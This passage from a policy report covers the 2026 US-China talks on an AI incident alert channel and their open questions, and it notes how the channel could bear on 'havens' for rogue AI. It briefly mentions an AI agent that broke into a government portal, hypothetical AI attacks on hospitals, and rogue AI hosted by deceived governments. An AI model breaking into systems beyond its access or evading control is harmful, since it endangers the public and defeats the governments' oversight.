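In September 2026, the United States and China began to set up the back channel that RAND's participants wanted. In New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng a system for reporting AI incidents, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

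China confirmed both the next day in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The main difference was the White House's use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. VietNamNet reported that neither government had defined an incident or said which agency would use the channel. Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and that the United States would not share its advances.

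According to specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the channel would first need both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other and probably assign technical staff. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two countries would be likely to use it if an AI agent broke into a website in either one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital.

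Triolo's point about company reporting may be the hardest to put into practice. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia that an agent had broken into a government portal. Governments cannot use a shared channel to warn each other quickly if the company that knows about the problem has not told its own government.

On 10 November Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He gave no start date or procedure for the alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China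 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. The agreement could discourage either government from giving an AI control of its weapons, but it would not restrain an AI that neither government controlled.

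The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the talks took place or settled how the channel would work. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even a working channel might not cover the cases most relevant to havens. Bessent described alerts about incidents involving each country's own models, which could leave out an American model running in a third country. As publicly described, the channel also doesn't require either government to admit inspectors or shut down a system. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. If he is right, the channel could help a government discover that it had been deceived into hosting a rogue AI, but it would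 give outsiders little help in dealing with a government that hosted one knowingly.
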